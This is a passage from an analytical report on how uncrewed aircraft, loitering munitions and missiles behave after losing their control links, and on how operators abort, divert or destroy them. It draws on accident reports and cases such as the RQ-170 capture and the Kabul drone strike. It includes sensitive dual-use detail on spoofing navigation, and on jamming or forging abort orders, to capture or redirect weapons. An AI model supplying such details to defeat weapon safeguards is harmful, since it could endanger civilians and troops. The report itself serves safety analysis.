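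The people inside the boundary can change too. An operator may draw a zone around an industrial site after confirming that it is empty, but an ambulance travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cross a 2-kilometre zone in less than two and a half minutes. A munition that searches for an hour may encounter many vehicles that were not there when the operator approved the zone. A geofence cannot distinguish an ambulance from an armoured vehicle, so the weapon's sensors or a human must do so.

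A smaller zone reduces the number of people who might enter it, but the buffer limits how small the zone can be. The buffer takes up 365 metres on each side, so a munition has no room for normal flight in a zone less than 730 metres wide, and an area of that size can still contain a village.

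## What uncrewed systems do when the link is lost

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its radio link follows instructions loaded earlier. On a large aircraft, these can cover many hours of flight, and they depend on the rest of the aircraft still working and the stored route still being safe. Accident reports on American Predators and Reapers describe what happened when one of these conditions was not met.

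### The lost-link sequence on an MQ-9

The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed American aircraft that a pilot and a sensor operator fly from a ground station. The uplink carries their commands to the aircraft, and the return link carries video and status data back. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2023 crash in Japan sets out what happens when the uplink fails:

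1. The flight computer waits for a set period, called the arming time, in case the interruption is brief.
2. If the uplink is still missing and the aircraft is below a preset altitude, it climbs and heads for a waypoint, usually in line with the runway.
3. Once it reaches that altitude at the waypoint, it begins its "emergency mission", a route stored in advance.
4. If the uplink returns at any point, the sequence resets. The pilot regains direct control, unless the aircraft was already flying itself when the link failed.

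The arming time involves the same trade-off as any lost-link time limit, between overreacting to brief dropouts and flying on uncontrolled.

Climbing helps because the radio link needs a clear line of sight, and the Earth's curvature hides a low aircraft from a distant antenna. Over flat ground, with the antenna near ground level, the maximum range is roughly

range in kilometres = 4.1 × √(height in metres)

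This gives about 130 kilometres at a height of 1,000 metres and 260 kilometres at 4,000 metres. However, climbing does not help if the antenna is broken, and it exposes the aircraft to more distant jammers.

The lost-link sequence starts only when the uplink fails. If only the return link fails, the crew's screens freeze or go blank while the aircraft still responds to their controls. This kind of failure destroyed an MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, on 8 March 2016. According to the US Air Force, the crew had no clear sign that the aircraft was still receiving commands. The throttle on one of their two consoles was at idle, so the Predator descended until it hit the ground. A crew in this position can start the sequence by switching off its transmitter, which cuts the uplink.

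### Who sets the route

The pilot is responsible for keeping the emergency mission up to date. The US Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires a route that accounts for weather, threats, terrain and restricted airspace, and the crew must check its status at least once an hour. On the way home, pilots delete waypoints as they pass them so the aircraft does not turn back towards the combat area if the link fails. At low altitude, they must also leave room for wind and for the turn the aircraft might make after losing its link.

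An hourly check is not enough by itself, because an aircraft flying at 220 knots covers about 400 kilometres in an hour, and a stored altitude that was safe over a plain may be too low to clear the next mountain range.

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B operated by US Customs and Border Protection crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. The Air Force's MQ-9 is derived from the same aircraft. Investigators found that several lost-link routes were outdated or badly planned. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US transport safety board, says a contractor had drawn the routes as loops. Nobody had a standard method for keeping the loops away from towns, and Customs and Border Protection accepted them as proposed.

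One pilot had set the lost-link altitude for take-off and did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed, the aircraft could have dropped below its reserved airspace, with less chance of regaining contact. The agency had also changed some routes without telling air traffic controllers.

Even with an up-to-date route, the Predator B could not have landed without its link. It would have flown around the loop until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it. The NTSB recommended adding a way for the aircraft to reach a safe crash site.

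The crash began when the pilot's console froze. The pilot transferred control to a second console, whose lever had been adjusting the camera but now controlled the fuel supply. The lever was in the cut-off position, so the engine stopped. The pilot did not realize this and switched off the transmitter to start the lost-link routine, which called for a climb to 15,000 feet, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. The aircraft began following its stored route but could not climb without engine power, and it soon descended out of radio range. The NTSB thought the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if the console had made the problem clear.

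### Choosing what the aircraft should do

Any default can be reasonable in one place and harmful in another:

| Default | When it is suitable | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The base is safe and the stored route is up to date | The route crosses air defences, or an enemy has falsified the aircraft's position |
| Hold | The interruption is likely to be short and the airspace is clear | The aircraft circles within range of enemy missiles, or runs out of fuel over a town |
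| Land immediately | A small drone is above open, friendly ground | The drone is over water, a busy road or enemy territory |
| Crash in a chosen place | The aircraft cannot land and an empty area is within reach | People have moved into the area, or an enemy can recover the wreckage |
| Continue the mission | The task is harmless, or the operator has just approved a fixed target | Civilians arrive or the target surrenders, and nobody can call off the attack |

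The default response can change during a flight. Under DroneUp's *Loss of RPIC Control Station Link* procedure, a delivery drone continues if it is already on its way home. If it is still outbound, it holds above the delivery point until its battery runs low. The drone maker Skydio lets the operator set how long its aircraft tries to reconnect as part of its return procedure. One set of US Air Force procedures for the RQ-7B Shadow, a small military reconnaissance drone, designates a single "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" so that the aircraft is already waiting in a suitable place if it has to crash.

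Most of these defaults require the aircraft to determine its position. If a DroneUp aircraft loses both its link and satellite navigation, it lands where it is, and DroneUp warns that it may drift in the wind and injure someone. An enemy who can jam both signals could therefore choose roughly where the drone lands.

The crew of an armed MQ-9 fires its weapons remotely, so losing the link should prevent any new shot. The Air Force also requires crews to keep live weapons two switch positions away from release, with the master arm switch off and the trigger released, until they intend to fire. Losing the link is harder to handle when a missile is already in flight, because the Predator's Hellfire missiles are laser-guided and the crew can no longer move the aircraft's laser away from the target.

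An aircraft that loses its link still carries any weapons the crew has not fired. A Predator that crashed after losing contact on 20 April 2009 was carrying a Hellfire missile, and the U.S. Air Force did not recover the wreckage until the next day. Because an armed aircraft may crash on the way back, its return route has to avoid towns and friendly troops.

### When the link comes back

Regaining the link can be dangerous too. On 22 August 2023, an MQ-9 touched down normally at Kanoya Air Base in Japan, and the pilot pulled the throttle back to idle, as the landing procedure requires. Three seconds after touchdown, the uplink failed, and the aircraft automatically applied full power and took off again. The uplink returned six seconds after the aircraft left the runway, and the engine went back to the pilot's throttle setting, which was still idle. The aircraft stalled and hit the runway 15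 seconds after regaining its link. Nobody was hurt, but the $21.5 million aircraft was a total loss.

The accident board blamed the loss of the link and the crew's response. Standard procedure was to push the throttle forward to match the automatic setting, or to switch off the transmitter so that the aircraft kept flying itself. The crew had known about problems with the link and had discussed what to do. But they had only 15 seconds before the link returned, and they did not realize that the lost-link system was flying the aircraft.

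The design made recovery depend on the crew responding correctly within that time. The system could instead keep the automatic settings until the pilot's controls match them or the pilot deliberately takes over. After the Nogales crash, the NTSB learned of a similar proposal to block transfers between consoles whose levers were in different positions. The drawback is a delay in an emergency, when the pilot may need control immediately.

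The same problem can affect weapons. The Department of Defense gives the example of a firing command that arrives just before the link fails. A safer design would require a new command once the link returns. The Air Force's MQ-9 manual tells crews practising attacks to watch that their laser does not switch from its training setting to the one for real targets after even a momentary dropout.

### Aircraft that strayed or disappeared

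The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it during a combat mission in Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote part of the north, according to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine later cited a New York Times report, based on documents disclosed by WikiLeaks, that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. The crewed aircraft was an F-15E fighter, which shot the Reaper down with a Sidewinder missile as a last resort, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*.

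The Air Force did not know the cause at the time, Harwood reported in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*. The lost-link sequence may never have started, or the Reaper may have been following a bad route. In either case, the last safeguard was a fighter that happened to be close enough to intercept it.

On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout flew into restricted airspace near Washington after its operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes into a flight from a naval air station in Maryland. Its default was to return to base, but it flew northwest instead, and the Navy found that a software fault had allowed it to deviate from its instructions, according to FlightGlobal. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a user's mistake contributed, and that the helicopter travelled 23 miles (37 kilometres) before its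 operators regained control from another ground station. It was then about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

The Fire Scout had a sensible default for a lost link, but its software did not carry it out. Operators ended the incident by using a second ground station, so spare communications equipment may be more useful than a more elaborate emergency route.

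Russia apparently shot down one of its own drones, an S-70 Okhotnik, on 5 October 2024. The stealthy combat aircraft, which weighs more than 20 tonnes, fell near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. According to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, analysts said that Russia had probably lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and that a Russian Su-57 fighter appeared to have chased it. Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence officials as saying that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort had shot it down for safety reasons. Janes reported the officials' account but could not confirm the fighter's type from video of the incident.

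EurAsian Times' *Russia's 1st "Stealth" Aircraft Shot Down* reports that the crash site contained the remains of a glide bomb, so the drone was probably armed. That makes a routine test flight less likely, although Russia could have been testing the aircraft in combat. The BBC suggests that Russia wanted to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands. If so, it only partly succeeded, because the wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory.

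Several Predators disappeared after losing their links. One lost its return link on 13 May 2009 and never came back, and nobody found a crash site, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). The US Air Force lost another in much the same way in 2011. A third lost its link on 4 September 2017 while flying normally at 13,000 feet, a minute after a new crew took over. Radar controllers and a fighter searched its emergency route but could not find it. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the 2017 case gives the cause as a lost link that the crew could not restore "for unknown reasons".

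That explanation is incomplete, because a Predator with a working engine and a sound emergency route should survive the loss of its link. Something else probably went wrong in 2017. A lost link may be the ground crew's first sign of a much more serious failure. In June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire on another Predator and damaged its electrical system, data link and flight controls, so it could not fly its lost-link route, according to the US Air Force.

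An aircraft can also keep flying for hours without anyone in control. The US Air Force's *Loss of control caused Predator crash* describes a Predator whose crew lost contact with it about eight and a half hours into a mission, after computer trouble in the ground station. The aircraft flew on for more than 12 hours, until it ran out of fuel.

These cases do not show how often lost-link defaults fail. The Air Force publishes accident reports on the aircraft it loses, but an aircraft that loses its link and flies home may leave no public record. A count of accidents caused by lost links would also be hard to interpret, because one investigator might attribute the 2015 fire to a lost link and another to a fuel leak.

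### The drone that Iran captured

Iran may have exploited a lost-link default when it captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, largely intact in December 2011. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an Iranian engineer said that electronic warfare specialists first cut the drone's communications, then falsified its satellite navigation so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. This method would not have required breaking into the drone's control link.

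American officials rejected this account. Fox News reported that one called it "ludicrous" and denied that Iranian weapons or technology had brought the drone down. Both governments had reasons to distort the truth, since Iran wanted credit for the capture and the United States would not want to reveal a weakness in its drones.

There are also technical reasons to doubt the Iranian account. According to The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), the RQ-170's lost-link procedure was to circle until contact returned, not to land. A false GPS position would therefore have moved the circle without making the drone land. Even if the drone had tried to land, the Iranians would have needed a clear runway with the same heading and elevation as the one at its base. A drone that expects the runway to be 20 metres lower than it is will fly into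 the ground. GPS specialists thought the method was possible but doubtful, according to Owano's *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (2011).

*Open Source Analysis of the RQ-170 Stealth Sentinel Loss to Iran* (Carr, 2011) quotes a newspaper article in which a US intelligence official described the default slightly differently, listing automatic self-destruct, holding and return-to-base mechanisms. If the drone could return to base by itself, the Iranian story becomes a little more plausible, but it may not have been able to land by itself. The official was also worried about a different method, in which hackers took over the satellite link. Whatever happened, the self-destruct mechanism did not stop Iran from getting a largely intact aircraft.

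The Iranian account remains unproven, but the attack it describes is a real risk for any drone that returns and lands by itself. Jamming triggers that predictable return, and the attacker then only has to falsify the drone's position. A drone that circles is harder to steal this way, but it gives air defences a predictable target. Crashing in a chosen place denies the enemy an intact aircraft only if the impact destroys enough of it, and a false position could also move the crash site.

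### Why stopping is not always safe

A boat that stops when something goes wrong can still be hit by another vessel, though stopping seems safer than anything an aircraft can do. Reuters reported that an autonomous boat made by Saronic stalled during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea Technologies, a competitor, made the second boat. Video showed the first boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

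A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had behaved unexpectedly while under tow, according to DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025). The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, according to the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025).

The reports attribute the collision to software, not to a lost link. But a boat that stops after losing its link would be just as exposed as the Saronic boat, since other vessels would still have to detect it and steer around it. It would also drift, and a 2-knot current would carry it about 22 kilometres in six hours, perhaps into a shipping lane or onto an enemy's shore. Holding position would prevent this but requires a working engine and accurate navigation.

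Preventing another towing accident requires a different precaution. People work close to a boat under tow, so its engine and steering must stay off even if the software malfunctions or receives a command. A physical switch that disconnects the engine would be more reliable than using the same software to keep the boat still.

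## Abort, recall and command destruct after launch

While the radio link works, an operator may still be able to stop a weapon in flight by recalling, diverting, disarming or destroying it.

| Action | What the weapon needs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A command link, spare fuel and a way to land | An armed weapon on its way back to its own side |
| Divert | Guidance that the operator can change in flight | An explosion somewhere else |
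| Disarm | A command link to the fuze | A falling weapon that still contains explosive |
| Destroy | A receiver and a destruct charge | Falling debris |

Operators can fully recall only a weapon that can land, such as a reusable drone. Pilots can divert laser-guided bombs and missiles by moving the laser. Disarming in flight is less common, although the Rogue 1 munition allows it. Command destruct is standard on test ranges, but operational missiles usually lack it.

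Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, compared the options for a nuclear missile launched by mistake. Disarming the warhead would be simplest and cheapest, but the target country could not see that it had been disarmed and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted an explosion that the target country could detect. A cruise missile would be easier to divert. Its computer could steer it out to sea, make it climb into view and switch on a beacon. Troops underneath a conventional munition likewise cannot tell whether its operator has disarmed it.

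A weapon that comes down intact can also reveal its technology. Russia obtained a crashed Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile. According to The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow Missile Falls Into Russian Hands*, the hardware could help Russia counter the missile, but the harm might be limited because the design had been in service for 20 years.

### Destroying missiles on a test range

A test missile carries a flight termination system, separate equipment whose only purpose is to end the flight, because a missile that goes astray could reach a town. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets out the requirements for American ranges. The range's safety staff operate the destruct console, so the people who want the test to succeed do not decide when to end it.

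The staff must send two commands, because the receiver ignores a command to terminate unless a command to arm came first. On one type of receiver, each command is a combination of audio tones. Termination must be irrevocable, and it must stop the engine and keep the debris within a small area. Stopping a solid-fuel rocket usually means breaking open the motor. For a winged vehicle, the standard suggests that it may be better to move the control surfaces so that the vehicle falls.

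The command destruct system has to work even if the rest of the missile has failed, so it needs its own power supply. No single fault may disable it, so designers normally fit two of each active component and mount them apart. The radio signal must be about 16 times stronger than the receiver's minimum in nearly every direction, because an out-of-control missile may be tumbling.

The standard calls for a reliability of 99.9% with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, proving this by testing complete systems would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. The council instead accepts a system that follows its design rules and passes its component tests, so the 99.9% figure is mainly an engineering prediction.

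Many systems also terminate the flight when a signal disappears. The ground station transmits a monitoring tone throughout the flight, and if a receiver on the missile loses it for longer than a set time, the missile destroys itself or crashes. This is a permission design, because the missile can continue only while it receives the tone. To reduce false alarms, engineers can connect the missile's two receivers so that neither acts until both have lost the tone. This does not prevent a false alarm when the transmitter fails, because both receivers then lose the tone.

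A fault in a test range's transmitter led to the loss of a Storm Shadow missile in October 2002, during the weapon's second live firing at China Lake in California. According to FlightGlobal's *MBDA looking at improvements including battle damage assessment capability*, the transmitter drifted off frequency and the missile lost contact. After four seconds without contact, the safety system made the missile climb, lose control and crash. The trials team kept the four-second limit for the repeat test because changing it would have delayed the programme by weeks, and that flight succeeded in January 2003.

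The missile lost on the range had no reported fault, and British forces nearly went to war in Iraq without the weapon. The council's standard accepts needless terminations if the missile's owner agrees to the risk and the termination endangers nobody. That is sensible on a range, where letting the missile fly on could cause an accident in a town. In combat, the same four-second limit would let an enemy with a jammer bring down every missile within the jammer's reach.

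### Letting the missile end its own flight

An autonomous flight termination system needs no command from the ground. Its computer compares the missile's position and motion with limits loaded before launch, and ends the flight if the missile crosses a limit, behaves erratically or breaks up. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes the US Navy's interest in such a system for test firings of submarine-launched missiles, which may take place far from any ground transmitter.

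The council requires at least two independent tracking sources, with no gap in the data longer than three seconds. An autonomous system may replace the command system only with specific approval for the mission, vehicle and range. Like NASA's Safeguard, such a system can enforce only the limits loaded into it.

### Why operational missiles usually lack a destruct system

The main objection to command destruct is that an enemy might use it. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024), citing Eric Schlosser, reports that the US Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct charges on operational nuclear missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate them all in flight. Thomas Power, one of its commanders, argued that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would allow someone with inside knowledge to "dud" the weapon.

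Frankel thought engineers could deal with this. The destruct command would be a random 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy guessing the code would have about one chance in 43 million. The government could split each code between several command centres to make theft harder. Once leaders had irrevocably decided on an attack, they could also send a separate code that permanently switched off the destruct receiver.

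This protects well against guessing but less well against theft, and Frankel acknowledged that nothing could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. The switch-off code limits the damage from a stolen code, but it also removes the chance to change one's mind. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that the equipment would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable.

Allen and Levin argue that modern encryption makes a secure one-way abort link possible. An intercontinental ballistic missile launched from the United States would take about 30 minutes to reach Russia, so time is not the main obstacle to aborting it. Hot gas around the warhead would block radio signals for part of its descent, but a command could reach the missile for most of the flight.

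Command destruct is also harder to use on conventional missiles in combat, where the transmitters, tracking and clear radio path of a test range may be missing. The Storm Shadow test relied on an aircraft to relay the signal to a missile with a range of more than 250 kilometres. US launch rules from the FAA (2008) forbid any gap in transmission long enough for an unauthorized transmitter to take over the destruct receiver, and continuous transmission would be hard to guarantee over enemy territory. After the Iraq war, Storm Shadow's manufacturer was still only considering a two-way link that would let a crew choose a new target after launch.

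### Steering a bomb away from its target

Laser-guided weapons are easier to abort because they steer towards the reflection of a laser that the operator points at the target. If the operator moves the laser to empty ground, the weapon follows. American forces call this "shift cold", according to Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic and International Humanitarian Law*. A bomb that relies on satellite and inertial navigation usually can't be diverted this way, because the crew loads its target coordinates before release.

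In late 2008, the pilot of a British Harrier dropped a Paveway IV bomb on a car carrying a Taliban commander in Helmand, Afghanistan. While the bomb was falling, the car stopped beside a group of civilians. The pilot used the aircraft's laser to guide the bomb into open desert, where it exploded without hurting the civilians, according to Helmand Blog's *RAF Pilot saved villagers by steering smart bomb away from villagers* (2009). British forces attacked the commander again a couple of days later, so in this case the abort only delayed the attack.

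How far a weapon can move depends on the time left. If it can accelerate sideways at a constant rate,

distance = ½ × acceleration × time²

A weapon accelerating at 10 metres per second squared, roughly that of a falling object, can shift its impact point by 500 metres in ten seconds, 125 metres in five and 20 metres in two. Halving the time cuts the distance to a quarter. Heavy bombs have to move further than small missiles to spare the same people because their blast is larger, and Just Security notes that they are usually less agile.

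Flight times range from under 30 seconds to more than a minute. To divert a weapon in that time, the crew needs clear live video, a sense of how important the target is and somewhere safer to send the weapon. Planners can choose an empty spot in advance for a planned strike, but often not for a target that has just appeared. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the American doctrine for air strikes close to friendly troops, added a discussion of post-launch aborts when it replaced its 2009 edition. Just Security quotes the doctrine as calling the abort "a procedure of last resort". Planners are not supposed to present it to commanders as a way of reducing civilian harm.

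That warning matters for autonomous weapons because their makers often present an abort function as a safeguard. A commander who expects to be able to call off a strike may approve a riskier one. The law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if they learn it would cause excessive civilian harm, and Just Security argues that an operator who can then divert the weapon somewhere safer must do so. But this duty applies only when an abort is possible, and it does not make the abort more likely to succeed.

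### Waving off a loitering munition

A loitering munition has an engine, so an operator can abort an attack without crashing it somewhere else. AeroVironment says its Switchblade 600 can circle to confirm a target before attacking. If civilians appear, the operator can call off the attack and later send the munition against the same target or another one (ASDNews, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, 2020).

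A wave-off is only a partial recall because the munition remains in the air with a live warhead. If it cannot land, the operator has to find another target or a safe place to end the flight before the battery runs out. An operator short of time may be more willing to accept a doubtful target.

The newest Switchblades keep the wave-off and add software that recognizes people, vehicles and ships. ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025) says the software works even when communications are poor. Jamming could therefore block a wave-off while leaving the munition able to recognize and track its target.

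There appear to be no public figures for any of these weapons on how often operators order aborts, or how often the weapon then misses as intended. The detailed instructions for American aircrews are usually classified. Published cases are likely to be successes, because an air force has much less reason to release video of an abort that came too late. The Royal Air Force released the Harrier video in 2009, when civilian deaths in Afghanistan were highly controversial.

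### How much time a supervisor has

Without such figures, a calculation gives some idea of when an abort could work. Suppose a munition dives at 100 metres a second from a point 1,000 metres from its target, so that it hits after ten seconds. The operator sees the video one second late, takes three seconds to recognize a problem and decide, and needs another second to get the command to the munition. The munition then takes two seconds to fly clear. These steps take seven seconds, which leaves three:

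margin = distance ÷ speed − (video delay + decision + command + escape)

The operator can stop the attack only if a reason to abort appears in the first three seconds of the dive. If a child walks into view after four seconds, the munition is 600 metres away and the operator cannot stop it in time. Even with a perfect link, the munition is in effect beyond recall for the last 700 metres of the dive.

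The two-second allowance for flying clear applies only to a shallow dive. A munition that can pull up at about three times the acceleration of gravity needs 1.7 seconds to level out from a 30-degree dive but 5.2 seconds from a vertical one. In a vertical dive, the whole sequence would take slightly more than ten seconds, so the operator would be too late even if the problem were visible from the start.

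Speed and workload reduce the margin too. The table assumes that a supervisor watching several munitions checks them one at a time, and it gives the margin for the last one checked:

| Munitions diving together | Speed | Time to impact | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 m/s | 10 s | 7 s | 3 s |
| One | 150 m/s | 6.7 s | 7 s | −0.3 s |
| One | 250 m/s | 4 s | 7 s | −3 s |
| Two | 100 m/s | 10 s | 10 s | 0 s |
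| Three | 100 m/s | 10 s | 13 s | −3 s |

The margin falls to zero at about 143 metres a second. The real limit is lower, because a faster munition also takes longer to pull up. Starting the dive further away would give the supervisor more time, but people near the target would look smaller on the video and be harder to recognize.

Spacing out the attacks helps less than one might expect. If ten munitions each begin a ten-second dive at a random moment within the same hour, the chance that at least two dives overlap is about 22%. A commander may also want the munitions to arrive together to overwhelm a defence, and one supervisor is least able to stop them in that case.

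All these figures use three seconds for every decision, but people's decision times vary. A supervisor who usually decides in three seconds and sometimes takes seven will sometimes be too late, even with one slow munition. Someone who has watched many correct attacks may also take longer to notice a wrong one.

### Supervisors who can only veto

If the supervisor has only a veto, the munition strikes unless the supervisor stops it, even if the supervisor is busy, confused or looking at another screen. If the munition instead needs approval before it dives, a slow supervisor causes a missed attack.

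The same weapon can work with either kind of human control. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, according to Just Security. The second arrangement gives the operator much more control.

Approval before the dive does not protect people who arrive during the last seven seconds, so a veto is still worth having. The veto is most useful earlier, while the munition is circling and a decision can take a minute without much harm. A designer could also keep a munition from diving until a supervisor is free to watch it. This would preserve the three-second margin for each dive, but some targets would escape while the munitions waited.

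A supervisor with more time may still miss a mistake. Analysts watched the target's car for several hours before an American drone strike killed civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Coffee or Die Magazine's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that the Air Force's inspector general found evidence of a child on the video two minutes before the strike. The inspector general suggested that confirmation bias had contributed to the decision to fire, according to The Washington Times (2021). The analysts believed an attack was imminent and may have too readily accepted whatever fitted that belief.

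This was a decision to launch, but a supervisor deciding whether to veto an attack has to make the same judgement from the same kind of video. Two minutes is 40 times the three seconds allowed for recognition and decision in the calculation. The inspector general recommended reducing the risk of confirmation bias. A second person who has not been following the target might help, but consulting one during a ten-second dive would use up the margin.

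## Whether an abort order survives jamming and forgery

An enemy can interfere with an abort order by jamming the real one or forging a false one. The effect depends on what the weapon does when no message arrives:

| Attack | Stop-order design | Permission design |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The stop order does not arrive, so the weapon continues | Permission does not arrive, so the weapon stops |
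| Forgery | A false stop order halts the weapon | False permission keeps the weapon going |

People under attack usually want the weapon to stop, so they would forge an abort order to a weapon that continues until told to stop, and jam one that stops when it loses its signal. An enemy who wants the attack to go ahead, perhaps because the weapon is heading for its owner's forces, would jam the first kind and forge the signal that keeps the second kind going. Anyone who can both jam and forge can make either weapon stop or continue.

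Combining the designs does not solve this, because a weapon that needs permission and also obeys stop orders gives the enemy two ways to end its attack.

Forgery is easier to prevent than jamming, because cryptography can make it extremely unlikely. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *EP for Communications* explains that encryption hides only the content of a message. A jammer can still drown out the signal without reading it. The best defence against jamming is to send very little information.

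### Why a short order is easier to protect than video

An abort order may need only a hundred or so bits, while live video needs millions every second. A receiver tells each bit from the noise by the energy it collects for that bit:

energy per bit = received power ÷ bits per second

With the same transmitter power, sending 10 bits a second instead of 5 million gives each bit 500,000 times as much energy. Engineers express such ratios in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten:

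10 × log₁₀(5,000,000 ÷ 10) ≈ 57 decibels

This assumes that both signals use the same frequency band and that the jammer spreads its power across all of it. In free space, the power received from a jammer quadruples when its distance halves, so the slow link can tolerate a jammer about 700 (√500,000) times closer. A jammer that could block the video from at most 7 kilometres away would have to come within about 10 metres to block the abort order.

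Spread spectrum can send a slow signal over a wide band. The transmitter spreads the signal using a code that the receiver also has. When the receiver reverses the process, it concentrates the wanted signal again and spreads out the jamming.

Pickholtz, Schilling and Milstein (1982), in *Theory of Spread-Spectrum Communications*, call the resulting advantage processing gain, the ratio of the spread bandwidth to the bandwidth the data needs. In a band 10 megahertz wide, the gain is roughly 3 decibels for the video and 60 for the abort order. The real margin is smaller because the receiver needs a minimum energy per bit and loses some of the signal. If these take up 10 decibels, the order can survive jamming up to 100,000 times stronger than its own signal, while the video signal has to be at least five times stronger than the jamming.

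The US military's Milstar satellites, built to resist jamming, at first carried only 75 to 2,400 bits a second on each channel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Milstar Satellite Communications System*. Frankel calculated that a distant satellite could send destruct codes to a nuclear missile at 160 bits a second using only 12 watts. The calculation allowed generously for losses, but the only interference it included was the receiver's own noise, not jamming.

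At 10 bits a second, a 128-bit abort order takes nearly 13 seconds to send, too long to stop a munition in a ten-second dive. Sending it in one second reduces the advantage over video to about 46 decibels, but the link can still tolerate a jammer about 200 times closer than a video link can.

### What the calculation leaves out

A hill can block the operator's signal without blocking the jammer's. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes this problem with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target by video. They begin to lose their link near the ground, where obstacles block the signal from a pilot up to 10 kilometres away, so the link is weakest in the last seconds of an attack. Pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and relied on inertia after losing control, and from then on nobody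 could call off the attack.

A jammer's range also depends on its power and antenna. If the jammer in the example had 10,000 times the power, or an antenna that concentrated its signal by the same factor, it could block the order from 1 kilometre instead of 10 metres. An antenna on the weapon that favours signals from the operator's direction helps, but it may point away from the operator if the weapon turns during its attack.

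A strong enough signal can also overload the receiver's first circuits. Processing gain does not protect against this, because the overload happens before the receiver separates the order from the jamming.

Some weapons must also avoid transmitting so that they are not detected. They can still receive an abort order, but they cannot acknowledge it or send the video that might show why it is needed. The operator's transmissions can also be detected, and a permission design requires them throughout the flight. Spreading a signal across a wide enough range of frequencies can hide it below the background noise, making it harder to detect and to jam.

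The most serious omission is the video link, which the operator needs to decide whether to abort. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes a January 2026 visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop, where control links had become "remarkably resistant" to jamming but video was still a "persistent bottleneck". One engineer said Russian forces were trying to blind the pilot, not take over the drone.

An operator who loses the video feed but can still send an abort order cannot see whether there is a reason to send it. Aborting whenever the video fails would be cautious, but the enemy could then stop an attack by jamming only the video, however well protected the abort order was.

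### Checking who sent the order

A drone can act on a signal from the wrong sender even when no enemy is involved. On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, crashed in the California desert after picking up a termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Norris reports that the signal came from more than 250 kilometres away and reached it because the drone was flying so high. According to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999), the drone received both the arm and destruct commands, so requiring two commands did not prevent the crash.

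In November 2001, the United States lost a target missile less than a minute after launch from Alaska. A spokesman said launch officials had destroyed it because they stopped receiving its data, according to Associated Press' *Alaskan rocket destroyed* (2001). But according to NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001), the missile was flying normally and was destroyed by accident while operators were transferring control of its receiver from a ground transmitter to one on an aircraft.

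*Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) lists both losses among the events that led American test ranges to develop encrypted destruct commands. Encryption alone might not have saved the Global Hawk, because the team at Nellis might have been using the same key. Flight International reported that the team was testing its transmitter for Global Hawk flights the following month. To prevent such a mistake, each aircraft needs its own key, or each order must identify its intended aircraft.

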